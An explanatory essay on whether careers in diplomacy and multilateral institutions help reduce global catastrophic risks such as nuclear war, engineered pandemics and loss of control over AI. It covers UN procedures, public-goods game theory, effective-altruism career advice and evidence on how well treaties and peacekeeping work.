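# Whether diplomacy and multilateral institutions are a good route for reducing global catastrophic risk

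## What do diplomats and international officials do about catastrophic risks?

Diplomacy is how governments deal with one another through official representatives. Multilateral institutions are organisations that states create and govern together, such as the United Nations (UN), the World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Governments have used both for decades against dangers that cross borders, such as nuclear weapons and epidemics. Some people worried about the worst of these dangers now argue that more people who share their concern should make a career of this work. Many in that debate belong to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and careers do the most good. Supporters of these careers say that the risks need international solutions and that the institutions lack capable staff. Critics reply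 that states keep the power and that one more official changes little.

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a worldwide scale, such as nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI). Existential risks are the subset that threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. There is no agreed threshold for "catastrophic". In *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the UN's disaster-reduction office and the International Science Council, Sundaram and Mani (2025) list several, including ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of losses, and the deaths of a tenth or a quarter of the world's population. They choose a tenth, while granting that the figure is arbitrary. Covid-19, which killed 7 million people and perhaps as many as 20 million, falls far short of that, as does the influenza of 1918,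 which killed 5.4% of humanity on the highest estimate.

Almost all of officials' work on catastrophic risks deals with smaller versions of them. Governments have built their institutions around particular hazards, regardless of the size of the disaster. The same treaty covers a poisoning with a biological agent that kills a dozen people and an attack that could kill a billion.

### Three ways of working

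A national diplomat represents one government and follows its instructions. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation in the effective altruism movement, describes the daily work in *Diplomacy*, a guide written by people with experience of US diplomacy. Junior and mid-level diplomats abroad prepare senior officials for meetings and draft cables, which are reports and recommendations to the ministry at home. Many spend long periods at headquarters, working on policy and coordination between departments. Diplomats posted to a multilateral institution also negotiate texts there.

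The rules make it clear that negotiators speak for their governments. According to the UN Environment Programme's *Multilateral Environmental Negotiator's Handbook* (2023), delegates to environmental treaty talks need credentials issued by their head of state or government, or by their foreign minister. The delegation works from a negotiation brief, national authorities clear its public statements, and afterwards it reports to the capital on how far the outcome reflected the national position. The United Nations warns students who play delegates in simulations that they, like professionals, may have to defend a policy they disagree with.

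International civil servants belong to a secretariat, the permanent staff of a multilateral institution. Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids UN staff to seek or receive instructions from any government. Their independence is limited, though, because member governments establish, control and usually finance these institutions, according to LSE's *Careers in international organisations*. Officials work within a mandate, the task and authority that the member states have agreed on together. Their jobs include programme management, legal drafting, research, finance and procurement, and secretariats also hire engineers, statisticians and public health experts.

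Outside advisers work at think tanks, universities, charities and foundations, and try to help diplomats and international officials. *International Policymaking for Longtermists*, a workshop by Stauffer, Seifert and Ammann for people who see improving the long-run future as a key moral priority, lists ten careers between research and policy. Four are for intermediaries: the knowledge broker, who connects researchers with officials, the trainer, the grant-maker and the policy researcher. One good example of what intermediaries work on is the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the treaty that bans such weapons. Many delegations to it have few people and little money. In *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), two staff members of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, argue that outsiders can explain technical developments in terms that delegates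 can act on, and can build practical tools for reporting. The states remain legally responsible for carrying out the treaty.

Some advisers have an official platform. The UN's scientific panel on AI has 40 members, whose role is only to advise. The United Nations stresses that they serve in a personal capacity and do not speak for any government, company or institution.

### How a proposal moves through an institution

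The UN General Assembly has 193 member states, each with one vote. Suppose someone wants it to set up a working group on laboratory-made pathogens and to ask the Secretary-General, who heads the UN Secretariat, for a yearly report on the subject.

Anyone can suggest an idea for a resolution, but only a member state or the Assembly's President may "table" a text, that is, submit it for decision, according to the United Nations' *Action Phase*, part of the organisation's guide for simulations. An official or adviser with an idea therefore has to find a government that will adopt it. The Secretariat can influence resolutions through the Secretary-General's reports, which sometimes contain recommendations that a government can build on. Governments can also build on the reports of expert committees. The text also has to fit an item on the Assembly's agenda. Many resolutions return every year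 with few changes, so the easiest way to introduce an idea is probably to add a paragraph to one of them.

A government usually writes the first draft and becomes its main sponsor. If the sponsor asks, the Secretariat helps, which gives its staff some influence over the wording but no right to insist on any of it. Other states may sign up as co-sponsors. Other delegations can argue for changes, but only the sponsors can revise the text until the whole meeting considers formal amendments. The Secretariat then translates the draft into six languages and circulates it, which takes at least three days.

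During negotiations, delegations consult their capitals. A diplomat in New York reports what the draft contains, who supports it and what changes seem possible, and officials at home decide what to accept. Delegates influence their instructions through what they report and recommend. Stauffer and colleagues describe this as a two-level game, in which each government bargains both with other governments and with its own ministries and domestic interests, and a deal has to be acceptable at both levels. A government can unintentionally break a commitment when its delegates agree to something abroad that it then fails to get through at home.

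For most texts in the full Assembly, the sponsor does this bargaining before tabling the text, so that the Assembly can act on it at once. Elsewhere, the negotiation follows the tabling, or the President appoints ambassadors to lead it. UNEP warns negotiators that a strong case on one issue may lose because governments need an overall package that offers everybody something.

Both halves of the imagined proposal would then trigger a cost estimate. The United Nations' *Overview of Programme Budget Implications process by the Main Committees* (2018) lists requests for a new report and decisions to convene a working group among the phrases that tend to do so. Sponsors like to add that the work should take place "within existing resources", but those words do not exempt a text from the procedure. Budget staff have at least 48 hours to consult the departments concerned and work out the cost. If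 the plan needs new money from the regular budget, an advisory committee on budgets examines the estimate, followed by the Fifth Committee, where member states deal with the UN's finances. The Assembly cannot vote on the resolution until the Fifth Committee has had a chance to state its effect on the budget. The Secretariat's estimate can make an idea look cheap or expensive, but the states decide whether to pay, and budgetary questions require a two-thirds majority.

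The Assembly can vote, by simple majority on most matters and by two-thirds on those that its rules class as important, including peace and security. It usually adopts resolutions without a vote, which the UN calls consensus. In one recent session it adopted 72% of its resolutions this way, according to the *General Assembly Simulation Handbook* (2026) from WFUNA, the federation of national UN associations. States that join a consensus may dislike parts of the text, and can explain their reservations afterwards. But if 192 members agree and one asks for a vote, there is no consensus, as the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN* explains.

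A single delegation can therefore hold out for concessions, but the possibility of a vote limits how far it can push. If the sponsors lose patience, they can call a vote, win it, and drop the compromises they had offered. So delegations that have already won concessions have a reason to press the holdout to give way. Where rules or customs exclude voting, that pressure is much weaker and every delegation has something close to a veto.

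The current talks on strengthening the BWC show how slowly such negotiations can move. They have run for four years across seven subjects, and after the August 2026 session the delegations had five negotiating days left to finish their report. NTI describes progress on a mechanism for reviewing new science, but a deep dispute over when states may restrict transfers of biological materials and technology. The chair, a Brazilian ambassador, repeatedly urged the delegations to compromise, which was about all a chair could do.

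If the Assembly adopts the proposal, Secretariat staff must organise the working group and write the report, because every resolution is a mandate for the Secretariat, as UNITAR, the UN's training institute, notes. Governments receive the resolution as a recommendation, so each country decides whether to tighten the rules for its laboratories. This helps explain the preference for consensus, because a state that voted against a recommendation is unlikely to follow it.

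Treaties and binding regulations go further because they impose legal duties on the states that accept them. They also take longer, and they still have to be carried out. Governments negotiated the WHO Pandemic Agreement for more than three years before finishing its text in April 2025. They postponed an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and drugs that result. In November 2026 they were still negotiating the annex, aiming to put it before the World Health Assembly the following May (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex by May*, 2026). The older International Health Regulations are legally binding, yet Sundaram and Mani cite an assessment that many countries applied them only in part, knew little about them or deliberately ignored them.

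### Which bodies deal with which risks

Members have given these institutions very different powers. Sundaram and Mani describe those of the nuclear, biological and asteroid bodies. For AI, the UN has the scientific panel already mentioned and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* presents the Dialogue as a platform for discussing cooperation and sharing practices.

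| Risk | Body | Strongest power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | IAEA | Inspect | Covers civil nuclear activities; enforcement is up to the Security Council |
| Nuclear and other threats to peace | UN Security Council | Bind | Each of five permanent members has a veto |
| Biological weapons | BWC | Bind its members to a ban | No system of verification |
| Pandemics | WHO | Bind, through the International Health Regulations | No enforcement; its emergency recommendations are only advice |
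| AI | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Advise | No authority over governments or companies |
| AI | Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Convene | Takes no binding decisions |
| Asteroids | International Asteroid Warning Network | Advise | Gathers and shares observations |
| Asteroids | Space Mission Planning Advisory Group | Advise | States and their space agencies decide on any mission |

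The powers a treaty grants can be hard to use. A member of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) that suspects a violation may ask for consultations and then complain to the Security Council. Russia did both in 2022, accusing Ukraine and the United States. The consultations ended without consensus, and the Council rejected Russia's draft resolution, largely for lack of evidence. It is unclear how the Council would handle a well-founded complaint against one of its permanent members.

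International bodies can sometimes do their job with weak powers. In late 2024 astronomers found an asteroid, 2024 YR4, that had a more than 1% chance of hitting the Earth. The international asteroid warning network, which can do little except share information, informed governments and helped to organise more observations, which had ruled out the danger by April 2025. It surely helped that no government had anything to gain from hiding the data.

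The WHO's Director-General is one of the few international officials who make important decisions. After hearing from a committee of experts, the Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern. But the declaration leads only to temporary recommendations, and during Covid-19 countries largely set their own policies on travel, schools and masks.

Much nuclear diplomacy is not in the table. The United States and Russia, which own well over 90% of the world's nuclear weapons, negotiated limits on them through their own diplomats, without an international secretariat. National governments and their armed forces still decide whether to use the weapons.

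### How people compare careers

People in the effective altruism movement use a handful of yardsticks to compare this work with other careers. Scale is how much harm a problem could do, or how much good would come of solving it. Tractability is how much progress extra effort would bring. Neglectedness is how few people and resources already go to the problem. The three fit together in a simple product:

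good done per extra person = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra person)

The formula's three factors are scale, tractability and neglectedness. Neglectedness matters because one more person adds 1% to a field of a hundred people but only 0.01% to a field of ten thousand. If the other two factors are equal, that person does a hundred times as much good in the smaller field. They rarely are equal, since a field may be small because earlier attempts failed, or because only people with a government behind them can achieve anything in it. The formula also suits diplomacy poorly because it counts an ambassador from a great power the same as a junior officer from a small state.

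The remaining yardsticks are personal fit and counterfactual impact. Personal fit is how well someone is likely to do in a kind of work compared with others who would do it. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person takes a job and what would have happened otherwise. If a secretariat hires a candidate who does the work 10% better than the runner-up would have, the candidate's counterfactual impact is about that 10%, adjusted for what the two of them would have done elsewhere. If the post would otherwise have stayed empty, all of the candidate's work counts.

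The good that diplomats do is hard to estimate, and 80,000 Hours distinguishes two ways they might do it. Some improve relations between states in general. This work is useful in many possible futures, but one person's contribution is hard to identify. Others focus on a single danger, such as biological weapons. Their effect is easier to trace, but it depends more on whether they picked the right strategy.

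A post with little influence can still be worth taking for its career capital, meaning the skills, contacts and credentials it provides for later jobs. A diplomat who has no say over a policy, or who thinks it mistaken, may still learn enough about how the system works to argue credibly for a different policy later, from inside or outside government.

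## Why do some people think that this work matters so much?

Four premises make up the case for these careers:

1. The gravest risks cross borders.
2. Left to themselves, states do too little to reduce those risks.
3. Multilateral institutions can correct this.
4. Additional capable people make the institutions better at it.

All four claims are empirical, so evidence could refute any of them. Economists can derive part of the second from a simple model, but only observation can show whether real risks have the costs and benefits the model assumes.

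How much a catastrophe matters is a separate, moral question. The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), a report on diplomacy by a policy group in the effective altruism movement, draws on an argument by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit thought that a war killing everyone would be far worse than one killing 99% of people, because it would also prevent all future generations from existing. People who reject this longtermist reasoning can still support similar policies. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* sets out an ordinary cost-benefit analysis in which many precautions are worth their cost even if future generations are given no weight.

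The easiest claim to defend is that the risks cross borders. The Global Priorities Project cites a model in which a war with 4,000 nuclear weapons would lower global temperatures by around 8°C and make it impossible to grow food for four to five years, including in countries that took no part. But a risk can cross borders without requiring an international response. If one country can deflect an asteroid, it can protect every other country without any diplomacy.

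### Why states do too little

Economists call protection from a global risk a global public good, because no country can exclude another from the benefit and one country benefiting doesn't leave less for the others.

Suppose ten states face a common danger, and each can pay $6 million for a measure that is worth $2 million to every state, itself included. A state that acts alone loses $4 million, while the other nine each gain $2 million without paying. If all ten act, each pays $6 million and receives $20 million in benefits, a gain of $14 million.

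All ten states would be better off if they all acted, but none has a self-interested reason to act. If the other nine have acted, a state ends up with 14 if it acts too, but gets 18 from their measures if it doesn't. Acting leaves it 4 worse off however many others take part, so a government that considers only its own gains and losses stays out. All ten governments reason this way, so none acts and they all end up with nothing.

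This is a version of the prisoners' dilemma. Inside a country, the government can solve it by taxing everybody, which is how countries pay for their armies. The UN cannot tax, and states choose which treaties to join. The economist Scott Barrett writes in *International Cooperation* (1999) that in a single round of the game, the lack of a central authority is "fatal to the collective good". But real governments deal with one another repeatedly, which gives them chances to reward and punish each other.

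Institutions can use those chances to change what countries gain or lose by joining a treaty. Suppose a treaty's members restrict trade with outsiders, which costs each outsider 5. Staying out then saves a country 4 but costs it 5, so joining is the better choice. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, combined trade restrictions of this sort with payments to cover developing countries' extra costs.

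States can also agree to act only as long as their partners do. Barrett's chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) explains why this works better in small groups. The threat to stop acting has to hurt any state that leaves, and the others have to be willing to carry it out. If four of the ten states sign up, each pays 6 and gets 8. If one then leaves, the other three would only break even by continuing, so they lose nothing by stopping, and the state that left gets nothing either. If all ten sign up and one leaves, the other nine still gain 12 each by continuing, and they are unlikely to give that up to punish the tenth. On these numbers, the agreement that holds together has four members and produces a total gain of 56 out of a possible 140. Something similar happened with the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which other countries carried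 out after the United States declined to join.

The Global Priorities Project gives several reasons for underinvestment besides free riding between countries. Most of the people who would benefit from preventing extinction have not been born and cannot vote. Officials have few existing rules to apply to new technologies. People also respond weakly to large numbers. In a 1992 study, one group offered $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, while a second offered $78 to save 20,000 and a third offered $88 to save 200,000. A better treaty would not remove these problems, because the governments negotiating it would still answer to living voters who think in the same way.

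Some underinvestment is a domestic failure, as in the campaign against smallpox. International assistance for the campaign came to about $98 million. According to Barrett's figures, eradication has been worth about $150 million a year to the United States alone, mostly because Americans no longer need the vaccine. The United States could have paid for all the international assistance and recovered the money within a year. Yet governments gave little beyond what the WHO's rules required, and the campaign nearly failed. Where a government neglects even its own interest, someone in its health or finance ministry may be better placed to help than a diplomat.

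### Which risks need everyone to cooperate

The ten-state example assumes that every contribution counts equally. Barrett distinguishes goods that depend on total effort from those that depend on the weakest participant or the single best effort, and the differences matter a lot for diplomacy.

Limiting climate change depends on the total amount by which countries cut their greenhouse gas emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, so large emitters have to act, but small ones can stay out without spoiling the result. Anomaly's (2009) review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* gives Monaco and Montenegro as examples of countries that can stay out. Countries are strongly tempted to free ride on each other's cuts.

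Eradicating a disease depends on the weakest participant, since the disease can spread again from any country that still has it. Suppose the measure in the example is worth 20 to each state if all ten adopt it, and nothing otherwise. A state that expects the other nine to act gains 14 by joining them and nothing by holding back, so it no longer has a reason to free ride. The effort can still fail if states doubt one another or if one of them cannot afford its share. If the poorest state cannot pay its 6, the others can cover it for less than 1 each. Anomaly points out that goods of this kind give every country a reason to care about the stability of all the others, because a failed state may be the weak link.

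A catastrophe with a known threshold has the same helpful structure. Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that a treaty can coordinate states quite easily if they know how much they must do to avoid disaster and the benefits of avoiding it are high. Uncertainty about the threshold undermines this coordination. Suppose that the disaster would cost each state 20 and that the number of states that must act to prevent it is equally likely to be any number from one to ten. Each additional participant then lowers the chance of disaster by ten percentage points. That is worth 2 to every state but costs the participant 6, so the ten states face their original dilemma again. Barrett (2012) argues in *Climate negotiations and approaching catastrophes* that such uncertainty leads countries to pledge less than their collective target requires and then do less than they pledged.

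Barrett thinks defence against bioterrorism also depends on the weakest country, because a pathogen released in one country threatens the rest. But a government can hardly check that every other country has secured its laboratories, and it receives only a fraction of the worldwide benefit from securing its own. Barrett therefore expects countries to spend too little on preventing attacks and more on limiting the damage, for instance by stockpiling vaccines.

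Other goods need only one capable provider. If the largest of the ten states values a measure at 7, it will pay the 6 by itself, which also protects the other nine. American researchers developed the polio vaccines for Americans, and the whole world now uses them. A system for deflecting asteroids is similar, though Anomaly notes that leaders may wait, hoping another rich country will pay. When no single state gains enough to act alone, a few can share the cost, as European governments did for the physics laboratory CERN.

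Applied to the main catastrophic risks, the scheme gives roughly this picture:

| Task | What the result depends on | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Deflect an asteroid | Single best effort | One state with a strong space programme |
| Invent a vaccine for a new pathogen | Single best effort | One rich state, or a few |
| Limit extreme climate change | Total effort | The large emitters |
| Prevent the release of an engineered pathogen | Weakest participant | Nearly every state, as the technology spreads |
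| Prevent loss of control over AI | Probably the weakest participant | Every state whose developers can build the most capable systems |
| Avoid nuclear war | Mutual restraint | The nuclear-armed states, above all the United States and Russia |

Barrett's book has a further category, mutual restraint, in which states agree on what not to do. It fits nuclear war better than the original three. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons does need many countries, but a war large enough to threaten civilisation would need the arsenals of two countries, so the Global Priorities Project's view that avoiding nuclear war takes cooperation by most or all nations seems too strong.

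AI is the hardest risk to classify. If a single uncontrolled system could cause a global disaster, everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer capable of building one, which makes international agreement very valuable. Agreement is less valuable if a careful developer could build advanced AI first and use it to protect everyone else, because the outcome would then depend on the single best effort.

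Governments may also not see AI safety as a public good. Anomaly criticises Barrett for stretching the public goods framework to cases such as genetic enhancement, where people disagree about what they want. The same problem could arise with AI if a government thinks a lead over its rivals is worth the danger. Diplomats would then have to change that government's view of its interests before there was anything to coordinate.

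States do seem to underprovide protection against most of these risks, but fewer of them require universal cooperation than supporters sometimes suggest. The need for it is greatest for biological risks. For nuclear weapons and AI, a few great powers matter far more than the other members of the UN, which is a reason to work in or close to those governments rather than in a body with 193 members.

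### Who has made the case

Early advice to effective altruists on this subject was cautious and had little to do with catastrophes. 80,000 Hours' *Program manager in international organisations*, an undated profile that relies on figures from 2012, recommended such jobs only to people whom they suited better than the organisation's preferred careers. 80,000 Hours admitted that it did not yet understand the area well. Its main argument was that international organisations spend roughly $1 million to $10 million on programmes per employee, so a capable altruist might do a lot of good by making that spending more efficient. This average is a poor guide to how much money any one employee controls.

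An early 80,000 Hours review of the Foreign Service, the US diplomatic corps, was also lukewarm. It considered the potential for impact good but limited, because reaching senior rank takes 25 to 30 years, according to *EAs should consider applying to join U.S. diplomacy*, a post on the effective altruism movement's online forum. The post itself recommends the service, even to people who expect to leave after a few years.

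The Global Priorities Project's 2017 report, funded by Finland's foreign ministry, made the argument about catastrophic risk directly. Participants at three workshops in Oxford and Helsinki produced more than 100 proposals, and over 50 researchers and policymakers helped choose three. The three were international rules for research on cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight, international exercises for severe engineered pandemics, and more attention to existential risk from governments and international bodies. Ideas for winning that attention ranged from training courses to a UN office for existential risk reduction. The report cited the Montreal Protocol as proof that countries can resist the temptation to free ride, but granted that many existential risks may be much harder to deal with. That caveat is important because, as Anomaly notes, the chemicals covered by the protocol had fairly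 cheap and effective substitutes, and Barrett regards both the protection of the ozone layer and the eradication of smallpox as relatively easy cases.

The report asked for international action but did not specify who should carry it out. Lisa G's *EA and the United Nations* (2022), another forum post, urged effective altruists to seek positions in and around the UN. Lisa G argued that the movement had overlooked the UN because it began with small interventions with measurable effects, while the UN is big, slow and bureaucratic. Yet no charity has the UN's mandate or reach, and the UN is the only organisation where all member states negotiate shared solutions.

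The evidence in the post is weaker than the argument. Lisa G credits the UN with preventing another world war, citing the large fall since 1946 in deaths from conflicts involving states. But nuclear deterrence, trade and much else also changed over that period, so we can't tell from the decline alone what the UN contributed. Many of the post's other examples concern relief and development, such as the billion vaccine doses that the COVAX programme shipped during the Covid-19 pandemic. One example does concern catastrophic risk: people affiliated with organisations close to effective altruism influenced *Our Common Agenda*, a report by the UN Secretary-General that mentioned existential risk and future generations. Getting those words into the report was a real but modest achievement, and they did it from outside the UN. Critics replied in the comments that the UN costs too much to reform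 and is too large to steer.

By 2024 the career advice had become much more positive. That May, Hilton (2024), in *New career review*, opened 80,000 Hours' guide to work on nuclear weapons with Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who chaired the conference that extended the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. The review of diplomacy, by Abi Olvera and Dan Spokojny, was out by August. The argument was now that problems that cross borders need international solutions, and that most diplomats lack the technical training these problems increasingly require. The efficiency of aid budgets was no longer part of it.

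The newer advice gives only limited encouragement to people who want to join the secretariat of a multilateral organisation. 80,000 Hours treats these organisations as one of several ways into diplomacy, and most of its examples of influential diplomats worked for national governments. In August 2026 it still listed its old profile of international organisations next to the diplomacy review, among about a dozen reviews of careers in AI safety and policy.

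### Would a more united world be safer?

A more ambitious argument starts from the long-run future. Many longtermists believe that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", in which the risk of extinction is unusually high but will later fall to a very low level. Their claim that preventing extinction now has astronomical value depends on something like this being true. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the risk of extinction or irreversible collapse this century at one in six. If the risk stayed that high in every century, the chance of disaster within a thousand years would be 84%, and avoiding it this century would gain humanity comparatively little time.

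*The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025) proposes that a world system of governance would bring the risk down. This means a set of global institutions that settles disputes with recognised authority, makes war between states much less likely and greatly eases cooperation. It could be a single world state or a close union of sovereign ones. Fewer wars between great powers would mean fewer occasions to use nuclear or biological weapons on a large scale. Less rivalry would weaken the pressure to develop dangerous technology in haste, as the Soviet Union did with a biological weapons programme that accidentally released anthrax in 1979. A body able to tax or sanction free riders could also solve the dilemma of the ten states.

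Jebari and Adler find predictions of such a system in three schools of international relations theory. Realists hold that states put their own survival first because no authority stands above them. Some realists concluded that nuclear weapons would drive states to accept common controls, since no country can defend itself against them alone. Constructivists stress ideas and identity. The constructivist Alexander Wendt argues that peoples want guaranteed recognition as equals, that only a world state can provide it, and that one will probably emerge within about 200 years. Liberals expect trade, institutions and democracy to bind countries together until war becomes practically impossible, as it has within the European Union.

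The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that a world government would help enough. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so a world government would have only about twenty times as much reason as the United States to care about human survival, which may be too little if the risk is very high. Jebari and Adler reply that the benefit comes mostly from removing war and rivalry, however much the government cares about humanity. This is a good reply, but it covers only extinction, and the Global Priorities Project also counts a lasting global tyranny as an existential risk. Past tyrannies fell partly because they faced competition from outside, which a world state would not face.

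The realist John Mearsheimer rejects the prediction itself. He argues that states must compete for power because no higher authority guarantees their survival. He sees international institutions as tools of powerful states, so he thinks states that value their sovereignty will not peacefully submit to them. He also thinks no state could unite the world by force, because oceans make it too hard to conquer and hold distant great powers.

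Jebari and Adler answer the point about oceans by arguing that nuclear-powered fleets, space-based systems, long-range drones and cyber weapons let a modern state project power much further than the British Empire could. On institutions, they say only that liberal scholars disagree with Mearsheimer. But the point about institutions is the one that matters to anyone weighing a career in diplomacy, because an international official can achieve little unless institutions sometimes change what powerful states do.

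Even if the liberals are right, the theory is less encouraging for an individual than it seems. It predicts that forces working over centuries will produce unity, whoever staffs the institutions. A diplomat might bring about the safer world slightly sooner, which would matter a great deal if the danger is as high as Ord thinks. But Jebari and Adler do not try to show that individuals can do this, and the public goods argument does not show it either.

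## Do treaties and international bodies reduce danger?

States can comply fully with a treaty without making anyone safer, because they may have promised only what they were going to do anyway. To judge whether treaties work, researchers therefore have to estimate how states would have behaved without them. Most treaties do poorly by this test, but UN peacekeeping does well, and at least one environmental treaty has probably helped to avert a global disaster.

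### How the average treaty performs

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), by Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues, is the broadest attempt to measure the effects of treaties. They screened 24,096 records, found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties between more than two countries, and pooled the 82 that reported their results in enough detail. The analysis covers 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties in existence.

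Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the World Trade Organization, even went along with less child labour, according to Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers. The areas closest to catastrophic risk did much worse:

- **Security:** The treaties had no significant effect in the intended direction.
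- **Environment:** The five treaties had no significant effect in the intended direction either. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* names the Kyoto Protocol and the Sofia Protocol on nitrogen oxides among those that did less well than trade treaties.
- **Humanitarian:** Again there was no significant benefit. The Fourth Geneva Convention, which protects civilians in wartime, went along with worse outcomes, as Yun, in *Most international treaties are ineffective, Canadian study finds*, reports.

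Hoffman and colleagues also compared four features of treaties: transparency rules, oversight, complaint procedures, and enforcement, meaning penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement seemed to help. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without it, Poirier said in an interview with Nautilus, *Do International Treaties Work?* But the result for enforcement rests on very few cases. According to Down To Earth, two of the five environmental treaties had an enforcement mechanism, and none of the 28 treaties on human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security matters did. This is weak evidence about how penalties would work against a state that wants nuclear or biological weapons.

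Treaties from small negotiating forums also tended to do better than those from large ones, perhaps because a text loses most of its content before a hundred governments can accept it. The measured effects were larger at signing than after ratification. Poirier and Hoffman think this may be because negotiating changes governments' behavior more than the legal duties do, but it could also be because governments sign treaties when they are already changing their policies.

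The pooled results show how clearly an effect stands out from the noise, not how large it is. The studies measured everything from trade flows to torture, so Hoffman and colleagues converted each result into a z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. An effect of 2% with a standard error of 1% has a z-statistic of 2. Four times as much data would typically halve the standard error, giving the same effect a z-statistic of 4. Trade researchers often have figures for every pair of countries in every year, and 180 countries make 16,110 pairs. Security researchers may have a few dozen wars or weapons programmes. Some of the lead for trade treaties may therefore come from having more data.

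On the other hand, the team had announced in a published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, that it would compare policy areas and enforcement mechanisms, so it did not pick these main comparisons to fit the results. Poirier and Hoffman also grant that many of the treaties either have not worked or lack rigorous studies. The finding on security treaties is therefore that nobody has shown a general benefit, which does not mean that they fail.

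### Which states sign

Countries choose which treaties to join, and this distorts nearly every study of what treaties do. Suppose that 60 countries sign a ban on some dangerous kind of experiment and 40 refuse. Ten years later, 3 of the signatories and 20 of the other countries run such experiments. The ban looks very effective because the rates are 5% and 50%, but it stopped only one country if 4 of the signatories would have run the experiments without it.

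The political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in 1996 that much of international law is easy to obey because the states that write the rules will later have to follow them. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* (Meyer, 2014) gives the example of Russia under the Kyoto Protocol. The protocol measured cuts in emissions against 1990, just before the Soviet economy collapsed, so the collapse had already reduced Russia's emissions enormously by the time it ratified.

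This distortion can also make a treaty look less effective than it is. If the countries that suffer most from epidemics are the most eager to join a treaty on epidemics, members will have more deaths than non-members even if the treaty saves lives. Repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, as Poirier and Hoffman suggest, and then carry on as before. Studies of the Convention Against Torture disagree even about whether it reduces or increases torture. Down To Earth describes one that found signatories were less likely to torture a year after signing, and another that found the treaty made torture more likely.

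Statistical corrections for selection exist, but experts disagree about them. One well-known dispute began when Beth Simmons found that governments that accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain foreign payments went on to follow it. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that most of this compliance reflected the kind of government that accepts such a rule. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, answered that a treaty can attract states already inclined to comply and also make them more likely to comply, and that von Stein's method depended on strong assumptions. They seem right about the first point, so evidence of selection doesn't show that a treaty has no effect, although it makes the effect harder to measure.

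Some of the apparent harm from human rights treaties may come from how human rights are measured. In *Treaties and Human Rights*, Chilton and Posner (2018) warn of spurious relationships, in which two unrelated things move together because of coincidence or an outside factor. Christopher Fariss proposed in 2014 that one such factor is that human rights monitors have become stricter over time. If so, a country whose conduct stays the same will get worse ratings, and a treaty it joined in the meantime will seem to have done harm. This matters for the Convention on the Rights of the Child, the worst performer in the synthesis, because part of the evidence against it is a fall in members' Amnesty International ratings. The convention's link to child labour needs another explanation.

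Meyer mainly objects that people read too much into violations. A treaty is effective if it changes what a state does, even if the state doesn't do everything it promised. For example, a country that would otherwise have cut none of a pollutant might promise to cut it by 50% and then cut it by 30%. It would have broken its promise but still done more than Russia did under Kyoto. Some governments join a treaty knowing that they will fall short, to put pressure on their successors.

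Experts also disagree about enforcement. The legal scholars Abram and Antonia Handler Chayes called attempts to write sanctions into treaties "largely a waste of time", a view that *International Environmental Treaty Enforcement* (2006) treats as influential but unproven. Manchin and Santi (2022) tested a similar claim by comparing binding and non-binding promises on labour standards, the environment or civil rights in trade agreements covering more than 180 countries. Neither kind brought consistent improvement. Penalties can also deter countries from joining. Bernauer, Koubi and colleagues (2013) examined more than 200 environmental treaties and found that some demanding provisions reduced participation, while offers of assistance raised it substantially. When a danger depends on the weakest participant, a lenient treaty that the riskiest country joins may be more useful than a strict one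 it refuses to sign.

### Peacekeeping

The evidence on UN peacekeeping is much better. The Security Council sends soldiers, police and observers to countries in or just out of a civil war. Because it chooses where they go, the selection problem applies here too, but researchers have tried to correct for it in several ways and mostly reached similar answers.

Virginia Page Fortna found in *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008) that peacekeepers tend to go where peace is harder to keep, so simply comparing places with and without them understates their effect. After adjusting for this, Fortna estimated that peacekeepers cut the risk of renewed war by more than half. In *Do UN Interventions Cause Peace?* (2008), Gilligan and Sergenti matched countries that received a UN mission with similar countries that did not. Peace lasted longer where the UN had gone in after a war, but missions sent during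 a war had no detectable effect on how soon it ended.

Larger peacekeeping forces seem to prevent far more deaths. Hultman, Kathman and Shannon (2013) collected monthly figures on UN personnel and killings of civilians in African civil wars between 1991 and 2008. Their model predicts about 106 civilian deaths a month in a conflict with no UN troops, and fewer than two with 8,000. In a 2014 study, they estimated that 10,000 troops reduce deaths in battle by over 70%. Observers, who are usually few and unarmed, had no such effect.

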